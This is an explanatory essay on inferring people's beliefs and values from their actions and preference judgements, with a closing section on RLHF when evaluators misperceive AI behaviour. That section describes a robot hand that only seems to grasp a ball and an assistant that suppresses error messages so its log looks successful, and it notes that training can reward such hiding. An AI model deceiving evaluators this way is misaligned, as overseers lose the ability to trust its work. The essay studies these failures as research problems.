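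Some of the others may have been sincere but mistaken. Levy suggests that people can become so absorbed in an entertaining fantasy that they think they believe it. Rewarding honesty would not correct such an answer, because the person is already trying to tell the truth.

For Levy, then, the stated belief belongs in the pair only if the person really holds it, and even then it may do little to influence her actions. Schwitzgebel would see that as a reason to doubt that she fully believes it. Both accounts give an observer reason to ask about the decision at hand instead of a general principle. Juliet's views on race and intelligence reveal little about why she rejected an applicant. It would be more useful to ask her, before she decides, how likely each applicant is to do the job well. Her answers might well be prejudiced, but they would probably be closer to the beliefs that guide her choice.

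## What can be inferred about beliefs and values together without asking?

An observer often can't ask a person what she believes. She may be a stranger on the street, appear only in old purchase records, or be unable to put her beliefs into words. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) wanted to give robots a model of what passers-by expect of them, but thought it intrusive to stop people and ask. In such cases, the observer can treat both the person's beliefs and her values as unknown and estimate them together from what she does.

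### Scoring every pair

The usual method is Bayesian inference. The observer lists the belief-value pairs and gives each a prior probability, which is how plausible it seemed before the person acted. He multiplies each prior by the probability that someone with that belief and those values would have done what she did, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. To find the probability of a set of values u after action a, he adds up the results for every belief b that might go with it:

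P(u | a) = Σ_b P(a | b, u) · P(b, u) / P(a)

Before Alice calls in the earlier hand, an observer considers money and Bob's favour equally likely to be her goal, thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she expects to win, and assumes that she picks the better option for her goal nine times in ten.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance that she would call | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to win, wants money | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
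| Expects to win, wants Bob's favour | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Expects to lose, wants money | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Expects to lose, wants Bob's favour | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.50, and the two rows in which she wants money contribute 0.37, so the probability that she wants money rises from 50 to 74 percent. But the increase depends on what the observer assumed about her belief. If he had thought her equally likely to expect a win or a loss, the same call would have left the probability at 50 percent.

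Watching her for longer doesn't remove the dependence. The first and last rows predict a call equally well, so no number of calls can change the four-to-one odds between them. If she holds the same belief in every hand, the probability that she wants money can never rise above 80 percent, which is the probability the observer initially gave to her expecting to win. If she is asked and truthfully says she expected to win, the probability that she wants money is 90 percent after a single call. If she says she expected to lose, it is 10 percent.

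Researchers often use uniform priors, which treat every possibility as equally likely, but the conclusions then depend on how the possibilities are described. If Alice either expects to win or expects to lose, a uniform prior gives each belief a probability of one half. If her belief is instead described as a probability of winning, anywhere from 0 to 1, a uniform prior gives a three-quarters chance that it is above one in four, the point at which her best choice changes. With this second prior, the observer thinks it likely that she wants money, although he has learned nothing more about her.

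Knowing what a person values can also help us infer what they believed. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. De Font-Reaulx points out that if we already know Ben hates anchovies, we have reason to think he made a mistake.

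How strongly Ben's choice of anchovies suggests that he wants them depends on how often he misreads labels and how sure we already were that he wanted tuna. Suppose he misreads one label in fifty, and we were 95 percent sure that he wanted tuna. The probability that he wants anchovies and read the label correctly is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, and the probability that he wants tuna and misread it is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, so he probably wants anchovies. The two explanations would be equally likely only if we had been about 98 percent sure that he wanted tuna. Asking Ben what is in the can would be an easier way to find out whether he misread the label.

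### A walk past the food trucks

People infer beliefs and values together all the time, and psychologists have tested whether the Bayesian calculation describes how they do it. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presented an early version of the model. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports the fullest test.

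In one study, people watched short animations of a hungry student, drawn as a triangle, looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building to look at the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People judged that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears.

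The path is informative because his belief changes halfway along it, and the observer knows when. Once the student has seen the far spot, he knows what is on offer, so by turning back he shows that he prefers Korean to Lebanese food. He must therefore have gone to look in the hope of something else. But the path doesn't show how much he wanted it. If the extra walking costs him 10 units of utility whatever he finds, he goes when

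p · g > 10

where p is his probability that the Mexican truck is there and g is how much more he would enjoy it than the Korean one. He might have been 90 percent sure and only a little keener on Mexican food (g above 11), or 20 percent sure and far keener (g above 50). The model's prior has to choose between these possibilities. If someone asked him how likely he had thought it was, his answer would replace the prior.

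Asking him what he believed would be even more useful when the far spot turns out to be empty. If he looks, finds nothing and returns to the Korean truck, neither people nor the model can tell whether he had hoped for Lebanese or Mexican food. If he then says he was sure the Mexican truck would be there, we learn that he prefers Mexican food to Korean without asking him about food. The commenter under the poker example had this same inference in mind.

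In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs correctly, dislikes walking, and usually takes the best action. The priors over his beliefs and tastes are roughly uniform. Over 73 animations, the model's estimates had a correlation with the average ratings of 16 participants of 0.91 for what the student wanted and 0.78 for what he believed. For a simpler version, in which the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlations were 0.72 for his desires and −0.02 for his beliefs. That version can't explain why he would go to look for a truck that wasn't there. A rule of thumb that used only the direction of his movements matched people's judgements about his beliefs about as well as the full model did (0.77), but did worse on his desires (0.62).

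In a second experiment, 176 people knew which food the walker liked but couldn't see where the three food carts were. They estimated the carts' locations from his path, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the model's.

These figures measure agreement with the people watching, not accuracy, because the triangle had no actual beliefs to infer. Baker and colleagues also left out five animations that no rational walker could have produced. They think people probably do plan efficiently when walking to lunch, so observers who assume this will often be right. They also think observers may make the same assumption in settings where people plan badly.

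### Closed shops and unlocked doors

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) applied the method to people with systematic biases as well as false beliefs. The bias they studied was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Someone who discounts this way would take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, since the 110 counts as 55. But she would rather wait 31 days for 110 dollars than 30 days for 100, until the thirtieth day arrives and she prefers the 100.

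In their main example, a woman walks to a vegetarian café by a long route. The short route passes a doughnut shop, and the long one passes a noodle shop, which is closed. Perhaps she knows she would give in to the doughnuts and is avoiding them. Or perhaps she wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The model weighs these explanations together, with independent uniform priors on her tastes, her beliefs, how steeply she discounts future rewards and how erratic she is. She probably likes noodles a lot if she was confident the shop was open, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence about whether she likes them.

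The observer learns much more from asking about her belief if she thought the shop was open, because then she probably wanted noodles. If she knew it was closed, he can rule out that explanation but still has to choose among the others, such as avoiding temptation or enjoying a long walk.

When 40 people wrote their own explanations of the long route, the three most common kinds matched the model's three most probable ones. People mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw a walker go to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, but 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café. The model's probability for that preference was 59 percent. The margin of error on the human figure was 7 points, so the participants as a group may have been evenly divided. Evans and colleagues concede that a few actions often don't identify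 a single set of preferences. They also want researchers to find a better standard for these algorithms than other people's guesses.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who would like coffee from a bakery in a closed courtyard. She could reach it by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise this, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes that she knows about this route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

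The researchers turned this into mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal, where some blocks had pale squares that a person could walk through. Each simulated walker went through three mazes. The hardest walker to interpret preferred pink but mistook the pale squares for walls, so she went to the pink goal in the one maze where the way was open and to the yellow goal in the other two. A model that inferred only rewards gave high confidence to a preference for yellow, because she had gone there more often. A model that also inferred how she understood the maze gave the right answer, as did 70 percent of the 100 human participants. In the three easier scenarios, at least 98 percent of participants were right.

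Across the four scenarios, the joint model's estimates of what the walkers wanted correlated with participants' judgements at 0.970 (p = 0.029), compared with 0.757 (p = 0.242) for the model of rewards alone. Four data points are far too few to show that the joint model fits better. The walker who preferred pink is better evidence, because the two models gave opposite answers in that scenario. The instructions told participants that each person always picks her preferred goal if she thinks she can reach it, and that some people don't notice the pale squares. Participants therefore did not have to work out how the walkers' beliefs and values were related to their actions.

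The maze with the open route showed which goal the walker preferred, because her misunderstanding made no difference to what she could reach there. In the other two mazes she went to the yellow goal, as someone who preferred yellow would have done. An observer who had seen only those two would have needed to ask whether she knew about the pale squares.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much an assistant could lose by ignoring a misunderstanding:

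γ · R / (1 − γ)² · D

where γ is the discount factor, R is the largest reward or penalty, and D measures the greatest mismatch between the true and believed results of an action. For a door that someone wrongly thinks is locked, D is 2, the highest it can be. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the limit is 180. But with these figures nobody's discounted rewards can add up to more than 10 or less than −10, so the loss could never exceed 20 anyway. The formula is informative only about much smaller misunderstandings.

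### Setting the goal to learn the belief

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* estimates people's beliefs first and then their values, rather than both at once. It starts with tasks where people's goals are known, and looks for beliefs about how the system moves that would make their actions nearly optimal. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the same people want in new tasks. The commenter proposed using beliefs to learn values, and this method adds an earlier step that uses known values to learn the beliefs.

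*Where Do You Think You're Going?* tests this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a falling spacecraft down between two flags. People tend to underestimate inertia, so a player might fire the sideways thruster too late and drift past the flags. An observer who assumed the player understood the physics might infer that she meant to land outside the flags. The researchers estimated what players thought each command would do, and these estimates explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. To help the players, software then used the estimates to work out where a player expected her command to take the craft, and issued whichever command would actually take it there.

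Even when a player's goal is known, many beliefs can explain the same actions. If the researchers watch only one task, they can explain anything a player does by supposing that she thinks every button leads straight to the target. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, since the same button can't lead straight to all of them. The researchers also tried a prior under which players expect only movements possible in the real game. In principle, their algorithm can also work when the goals are unknown, but they found that the right beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

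I doubt asking players to describe the physics would help much, because people can steer by expectations they have never put into words. It might work better to pause the game and ask a player to point to where the craft will be in two seconds.

Brooks and Szafir also set the goals and, unusually, knew what their participants believed. People moved a character across a grid, past a robot, to a goal. Before each set of trials, the researchers told them whether the robot would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed point or chase them. Participants had to predict its next move correctly before they could start. For 92 people, the Bayesian method identified the right belief from their path 45.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

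Most of the errors came from confusing beliefs that call for the same behaviour. A robot that stands still and one with a fixed destination are both safe to pass closely, while it is best to avoid both a robot that moves at random and one that gives chase. This limits what an observer can learn about beliefs from actions, but it need not affect what he learns about values. If two beliefs lead to the same path for every goal, he doesn't need to know which one the person holds to infer the goal.

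Brooks and Szafir then treated the goals as unknown and estimated goal and belief together. They had expected this to identify the goal better than assuming that people saw the robot as a fixed obstacle, but they found no clear difference. As people approached a goal, it became obvious where they were going, so asking them about the robot would have added almost nothing in this task.

### Wanting something for what it leads to

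It is harder when people choose a thing for the sake of something else. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A standard algorithm might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine will help. If v is how bad she thinks the flu would be, being vaccinated is worth

[P(flu without the vaccine) − P(flu with it)] · v

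to her. If she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 percent and puts v at 100, the vaccination is worth 15. It would also be worth 15 to someone who thought the vaccine cut the risk only to 17 percent but put v at 500. Both would put up with the same queue at the clinic. Now offer them a new drug that they both accept will remove the risk completely. It is worth 20 to Miriam and 100 to the other patient. To predict this from the queue at the clinic, an observer would have to ask how well they thought the vaccine worked.

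De Font-Reaulx argues that people's values are largely connected in this way, and that an AI should therefore infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. He offers an example but no experiment. He is sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten things that almost everyone cares about. This inference is safe because almost everyone agrees about what scorpions do. When people disagree about something's effects, as they do with vaccines, the inference is only as reliable as the observer's information about their beliefs.

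### Choosing between clips

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a way to recover what people want for its own sake, even when people hold wrong beliefs that the observer doesn't know. The observer shows them pairs of short clips of a robot and asks which they prefer, instead of watching them act. A clip, or partial trajectory, records a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and the action taken in each state before the last.

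Suppose a robot is in the second of ten cells in a row, and treasure is in the ninth. A person wants the robot to reach it quickly, so each step has a reward of −1. In one clip the robot moves one cell to the left, and in the other it moves two cells to the right. The second clip seems better, unless the person thinks the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving at the left end reappears at the right. She would then prefer the first, because she would think it leaves the robot two steps from the treasure.

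To learn from such choices, an observer needs a theory of how people score clips, and Marklund and Van Roy compare three. The partial return adds up the rewards within the clip:

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)

The cumulative advantage adds up how far each action fell short of the best one available, where Q* is the value of taking the action and V* the value of acting as well as possible:

Σₜ [Q*(sₜ, aₜ) − V*(sₜ)]

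The bootstrapped return adds up the rewards within the clip and then adds V(s_T), the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of the rewards still to come:

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Leaving out the treasure itself, which adds the same amount in every case, the scores in this example are as follows.

| Score | One step left | Two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, whatever she believes | −1 | −2 |
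| Cumulative advantage, if she thinks the row wraps | 0 | −4 |
| Cumulative advantage, if she thinks it doesn't | −2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, if she thinks the row wraps | −3 | −7 |
| Bootstrapped return, if she thinks it doesn't | −9 | −7 |

Under the partial return, everyone prefers the shorter clip, so an observer who assumes it can explain a choice of the right-hand clip only by supposing that the person likes the robot to move right. The cumulative advantage allows for beliefs, but an observer who uses it must assume they are correct. If the observer knows that the row doesn't wrap and the person chooses the left-hand clip, he will infer that she wants something at the left end. A robot trained on the inferred reward would walk into the wall. Under the bootstrapped return, he can instead attribute her choice to a mistaken estimate of what comes next, V, and leave r unchanged.

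Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The first is that the person ranks infinite futures by adding up rewards from a single function. The second is that she imagines the robot continuing from every clip with the same policy and transition probabilities, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. What she imagines may be false, but she must believe that the time the robot spends in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where the clip ends. This excludes someone who thinks that one clip leaves the robot in a pit forever and another doesn't.

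The Alignment Theorem shows that if the axioms hold, some pair of functions r and V gives bootstrapped returns that match all of a person's preferences between clips. It also shows that in any such pair, r ranks complete futures as she does. Her beliefs affect r only by adding the same constant to every reward.

Comparing a clip with a still picture, which is a clip of zero length, shows how the separation works. The woman who thinks the row wraps gives −3 to the clip in which the robot steps left and −2 to a picture of the robot already in the leftmost cell. Both end in the same place, so V cancels out, and the difference of 1 is the penalty for a step.

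The two clips of the robot moving left and right could not have shown this, because they start in the same cell. Consider another woman who expects nothing after a clip ends, doesn't mind the robot moving left, and values each move to the right at −2. She scores those clips at 0 and −4, the same difference as for the first woman. If the robot's moves are predictable, a reward function of this kind can imitate the first woman's choices between any two clips with a common start. But only the second woman is indifferent between the leftward clip and the still picture, so the observer has to include comparisons between clips that start in different places.

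Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls. The other thought the grid wrapped around, so they placed a high value on every corner. The two often disagreed about which of two clips was better. The method recovered the same reward function from either person's choices, with a typical error of about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale after roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips. Learning was slower when the estimates of future reward were large, and faster when both clips ended in the same state.

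That is a lot of comparisons for 25 cells, but the method has to estimate 50 numbers, a reward and a future value for each cell. An observer who asked whether the robot could pass through walls, and who also knew how the person expected it to move, could calculate the future values from the rewards and would have only 25 numbers to estimate. The theorem shows that asking about beliefs isn't necessary here, but asking could still save a lot of work.

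The simulated people also chose according to the bootstrapped return, as the method assumes, but real people may not. If they use the partial return, the method still works, because it can set V to zero everywhere. If they use the cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three methods reliably recovers what they want, though asking them what they believe could correct the worst of the error. If the woman said she thought the row wrapped, the observer could calculate advantages from her beliefs instead of the true layout, and would not need to suppose that she wanted something at the left end. He would still face the ambiguity between reward functions that Rawat and Rust describe.

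All of this is consistent with the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal the values of someone who may be irrational. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people choose the clip they prefer more often than not. Someone who usually chose the clip she liked less would make the same choices as a person with the opposite rewards and the opposite estimates of the future. They also assume that her rewards depend only on states and actions that the clip shows. For this reason, they say, their assumptions may be weaker than those needed by an observer who only watches people act. When a woman sends the robot left, her choice depends on both what she wants and what she expects to happen. When she judges a clip in which the robot has already reached the treasure, she doesn't have to predict whether it will.

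## What if people are judging an AI whose behaviour they misunderstand?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses one algorithm to infer a reward function from people's judgements of an AI's behaviour and another to train the AI to earn as much of that reward as possible. This can go wrong when people misunderstand the behaviour, because their ratings reflect what they believe the AI did. Someone comparing clips of a robot has to see correctly what it did, even though she doesn't have to predict what it will do next.

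In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human feedback to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. As Lang and Forré recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was in front of the ball and only seemed to be holding it. An algorithm that assumes the evaluators saw what happened will infer that they want the hand to hover in front of the ball. To infer from their approval that they want it to grasp the ball, we need to know that they thought it had.

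### What the evaluator couldn't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* how much we can learn from people's choices when they see only part of what an AI did. If people see everything, we can use enough comparisons to work out the total reward, or return, of every sequence of events, up to a harmless constant. The usual model of mistakes assumes that people choose the sequence with the higher return more reliably when the difference is bigger, so someone who picks one sequence over another 73 percent of the time values it one unit more.

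An evaluator who sees only an observation o has to guess what lies behind it. If she gives each sequence s a probability B(s|o), and G(s) is its return, she judges the observation by

Σₛ B(s|o) · G(s)

Her choices therefore reveal average returns over the sequences she considers possible. Lang and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of her probabilities, we can recover the returns only up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every change to the returns that averages to zero under all her beliefs and that some set of rewards for individual states could produce.

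In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can install a package normally or use a command that suppresses error messages, and if the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way. Suppose she sees a success, thinks it 90 percent likely that the assistant installed the package normally, and values what she sees at 5. If a normal success is worth x to her and a success with suppressed errors is worth y, we know only that

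0.9x + 0.1y = 5

Her actual values may be x = 5 and y = 5, but x = 0 and y = 50 would fit her choices just as well. Training on the second pair would reward the assistant for hiding its errors, even though we knew exactly what she believed.

In another example, a package doesn't appear in the log, so the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant installed it silently or skipped it. Here her choices do determine the returns, because only one kind of change to the returns would leave her choices the same, and no set of rewards for individual states could produce it.

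Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator, giving it two different sets of beliefs in each. Ordinary training produced the best behaviour in none of these four cases. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs produced it in three, but the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid its errors.

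### Thinking in features

Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball or scratched the table, since nobody has a probability in mind for every possible sequence of events on a computer. Their "human belief model" contains a list of these features, how strongly each is really present in anything the AI might do, and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present in what she sees. It can also include limits on what she might value.

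Let Rᵢ be how much she values feature i. If λᵢ is the true strength of the feature and εᵢ is the strength she believes it has, then

true value = Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ

her rating = Σᵢ εᵢRᵢ

Her values are the same in both equations. If we know her beliefs and her ratings, we can try to solve the second equation for her values and use them in the first.

For example, suppose an evaluator values grasping the ball at x and scratching the table at y. In one clip, the hand hovers in front of the ball. She thinks it has grasped the ball and gives it 10. In another, the hand grasps the ball and scratches the table. She notices both and gives it 4. So

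x = 10

x + y = 4

and y is −6. The true value of the first clip is zero, since the hand neither grasped the ball nor scratched the table. She misread that clip, but we can still work out her values correctly. An algorithm that ignored her beliefs would have valued hovering at 10.

She doesn't have to be certain of what she saw. If she had thought there was only a 50% chance of a scratch in the second clip, we could count its believed strength as 0.5. She would then have rated the clip 7, and we would still find that y is −6.

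Suppose the hand hides the scratch from the camera. She believes she has seen a successful grasp in both clips and gives both 10, so we learn that x is 10 but nothing about y. Her ratings would be the same whether she disliked scratches or loved them, and more clips from the same angle wouldn't help. One clip in which she noticed a scratch would be enough for us to learn y, even if she missed the scratches in all the others. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which someone approves computer code without noticing a security flaw. That person's ratings are compatible with liking security flaws until they rate code in which they notice one.

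Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if her ratings determine the true value of anything the AI could do. They prove this holds if we can write the true features of every possible behaviour as a weighted sum of the features she believes she saw. In the first version of the example, she believed she saw a grasp without a scratch, (1, 0), and a grasp with a scratch, (1, 1). Subtracting the first from the second gives a scratch without a grasp, (0, 1), so we can work out the value of any combination. In the second version, she believed she saw (1, 0) both times, and no multiple of that includes a scratch.

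We may need fewer ratings if we already know something about a person's values. In another of the paper's examples, a child's ratings of four stories reveal how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Three stories would be enough if we knew that children dislike moral lessons exactly as much as they like being scared.

A model can also be complete without letting us work out the value of each feature. If the hand can't grasp the ball without scratching the table, we only need to know x + y. But that sum will no longer be enough if someone builds a hand that can do one without the other.

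### When we don't know what the evaluator has in mind

In practice, researchers don't have a list of the features an evaluator thinks about. Lang and Forré show that researchers can use a different list if their model covers hers. A model covers hers if, whatever her values are, some set of values for the researchers' features would reproduce both her ratings and the true value of everything the AI might do. If the covering model is also complete, the researchers can use it to recover what she wants.

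Suppose she thinks only about "damage", while the researchers list scratches and dents separately. Their model covers hers, because they can reproduce her judgements by giving scratches and dents the same value. But a longer list can leave more ambiguity about what she values. If she has seen scratches but no dents, her ratings show how she values damage in her own model. In the researchers' model, a dent could still have any value. To determine it, they would have to show her a dent or assume that she minds both kinds of damage equally.

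Lang and Forré make an assumption of this kind in a small example where a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell some positions from their mirror images. A model that assigns each position a separate value leaves open the possibility that she likes the hand to press the button in one position and dislikes it in the mirror image, because the two values would cancel out in all her ratings. Assuming that she doesn't care about orientation removes the ambiguity.

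The researchers also propose using a foundation model, a large neural network trained on a broad range of data, so that nobody has to write a list of features. When such a network processes text or video, it produces a long series of internal numbers. The researchers would first give the network only what the evaluator saw and use the resulting numbers in place of her beliefs. They would then find the weights on these numbers that best predict her ratings. Finally, they would give the network the full record of what the AI did and apply the same weights to the new numbers. If the record shows that the hand never touched the ball, the hand should no longer get credit for grasping it.

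The proposal relies on evidence that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. It also requires the network to make the same mistakes as the evaluator when it sees what she saw. If she was wrong only because she couldn't see something, giving the network the same view may be enough to reproduce her mistake. But if she missed a security flaw because she isn't a good enough programmer, a capable network might notice it. Her high rating would then make it seem that she approves of the flaw.

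Lang and Forré suggest three ways to make the network as fallible as the evaluator. Researchers could prompt it to think like a typical evaluator, train it further to do so, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They acknowledge that a prompt may change what a network writes without changing its internal numbers. They call the proposal preliminary and report no test of it, but suggest testing it first with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known. It is unclear whether anyone has tested it since.

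### What evaluators think the AI can do

An evaluator can see a clip correctly and still be wrong about the AI. Dandekar and colleagues found that people favoured cautious driving more often after watching a self-driving car crash than after watching it drive safely. They suggest a model in which people judge an action by how much better or worse it is than what they expect the agent to do in that situation, assuming the agent then behaves as they expect. As with the bootstrapped return, the evaluator's judgement depends on a future she imagines.

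In one of their examples, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that leads to a further choice between winning 10 and losing 10. If the evaluator thinks the agent will make the wrong choice with probability q, the risky action is worth

10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

At q = 0.6 this is −2, so she prefers the safe action. An observer who assumed she expected perfect play might conclude that she didn't care about winning. He could avoid this mistake by asking her what she expected the agent to do.

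Dandekar and colleagues focus more on what evaluators should believe for the training to go well. They argue that evaluators should generally have in mind the best agent the training could produce, which may be far from perfect. Under simplifying assumptions, including single-step clips and evaluators who never choose by mistake, they prove that misjudging the value of an action by δ lowers the trained agent's performance by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For example, if δ is 1 and γ is 0.9, performance falls by at most 10.

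The test used simulated evaluators, who compared routes across a grid with a goal and two cliffs. After training, the agent made random moves at a fixed rate that the evaluators might have misjudged. The table shows the agent's average return.

| Random moves the evaluator expects | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
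| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. But when the agent made 10 percent random moves, it did better if the evaluator expected none. Beliefs closer to the truth didn't always give better results either. An agent that made no random moves did better with an evaluator who expected 50 percent than with one who expected 30.

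In the driving study, 259 people each compared 15 pairs of videos, all showing legal driving, and 146 of them passed the researchers' checks. To test whether the first video had changed people's beliefs, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 rate their written comments about the car's skills. The ratings were lower among people who had seen the crash.

These comments are only a rough guide to what people believed. If people had estimated the probability of a crash, their answers would have revealed more about how much they wanted to avoid one. In the same way, a man's estimate of his risk of burglary, together with the price he paid for a lock, helped to show how much he minded being burgled.

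### How wrong can a belief model be?

Suppose the evaluator still values a grasp at 10 and a scratch at −6. She sees a clip with a grasp and believes with strength b that it also shows a scratch, so she rates it 10 − 6b. If we already know that she values a grasp at 10 but think the strength of her belief is c, we will infer that she values a scratch at −6b/c. If b is 0.9 and we assume 1, we get −5.4, which is close. But if b is 0.1 and we assume 0.2, we get −3, half the true figure. We misjudged her belief by 0.1 both times, but this distorted our estimate much more when her belief was weak.

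Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs lead to at most proportionally small errors in the inferred returns. But their limit on the error grows when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish between different sets of values. Lang and Forré have no such result for a model that only approximately covers the evaluator's own, and leave the question to future research.

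In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask the same question about learning from what people do. They first prove that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, an almost perfect model of their behaviour can still lead to very large errors about their values.

For example, suppose we record a driver doing 61.3 kilometres per hour. In our model, relaxed drivers choose speeds evenly across a 20-kilometre-per-hour range that includes 61.3, while drivers in a hurry rarely go that slowly, so we conclude that she is relaxed. But suppose drivers in a hurry also have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a speed within one particular billionth of a kilometre per hour, which contains the speed we recorded. Then a hurried driver is about two million times as likely as a relaxed one to drive at exactly that speed. Our model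 was wrong about 1 drive in 10,000, yet it led us to the wrong conclusion.

This example depends on a strange habit that coincides exactly with the data. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, and prove a more encouraging result for behaviour that changes smoothly with people's values. Roughly, once an action has become less likely as someone's values change in one direction, it must not become more likely again as they change further. If both the real behaviour and the model meet a strict version of this condition, then on average

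(error in values)² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour in the situations they encounter, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on values. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, but we would have to reduce D to a quarter of its value to halve the limit on the error itself.

They also calculate how large D could be if the model is wrong about what the person believes their actions will do. If Δ is the largest mismatch between the assumed and actual beliefs, R is the largest possible reward and n is the number of actions, then

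D ≤ 2nRΔ / (1 − γ)²

With four actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 800Δ. Even a mismatch of Δ = 0.01 gives a limit of 8. A D of 8 could mean the model assigned a probability of only about 1 in 3,000 to what the person did. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the mismatch is tiny.

Their experiments gave better results than this limit suggests. They simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, undervalued later rewards or were still learning a task. They also collected data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and gradually made their model of the players more like this program. The estimate of what the players wanted improved as the model did, and small errors in the model did not cause very large errors in the estimate. But the algorithm had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

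Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model would identify a person's values, so their guarantee doesn't apply when the evaluator never notices a scratch. Lang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate for the more general point that a wrong assumption about how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about their values.

### Asking the evaluator what happened

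Researchers could ask an evaluator what she believes instead of modelling it. After she rates a clip, they could ask whether the hand grasped the ball and whether it scratched the table. In the two-feature example, her answers would give us all the beliefs we need. Asking after the rating would be better than asking before, because a question about the table might make her look for scratches she would otherwise have missed.

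"I couldn't see the table" would also be a useful answer, because it would show that her rating contained no information about scratches and that the researchers should film from another angle. But they would have to think to ask about scratches. Her answer might also differ from the belief behind her rating, since people don't always act on the beliefs they sincerely report.

Lang and colleagues also mention letting evaluators question the AI about what it did. This could correct an evaluator's beliefs before she gives a rating, but only if the AI's answers are accurate and she can understand them. Lang and colleagues say this requires researchers to find out what an AI system has represented about the world and translate it into human concepts, which is an unsolved problem.

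A limited search found no 2026 studies that ask evaluators what they think an AI did. The closest is *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which analyses how people revise their beliefs about an AI as they find out whether it was right. Participants can delegate tasks to the AI, and they report their belief about it after each result. The paper compares these reports with a standard statistical rule. Under this rule, for example, someone who starts out thinking the AI is right half the time, and gives that opinion the weight of ten observations, should move to 60 percent after seeing it get four tasks right and one wrong. Such reports could show how capable an evaluator thinks an AI is, but not whether she thought the robot hand had grasped the ball.
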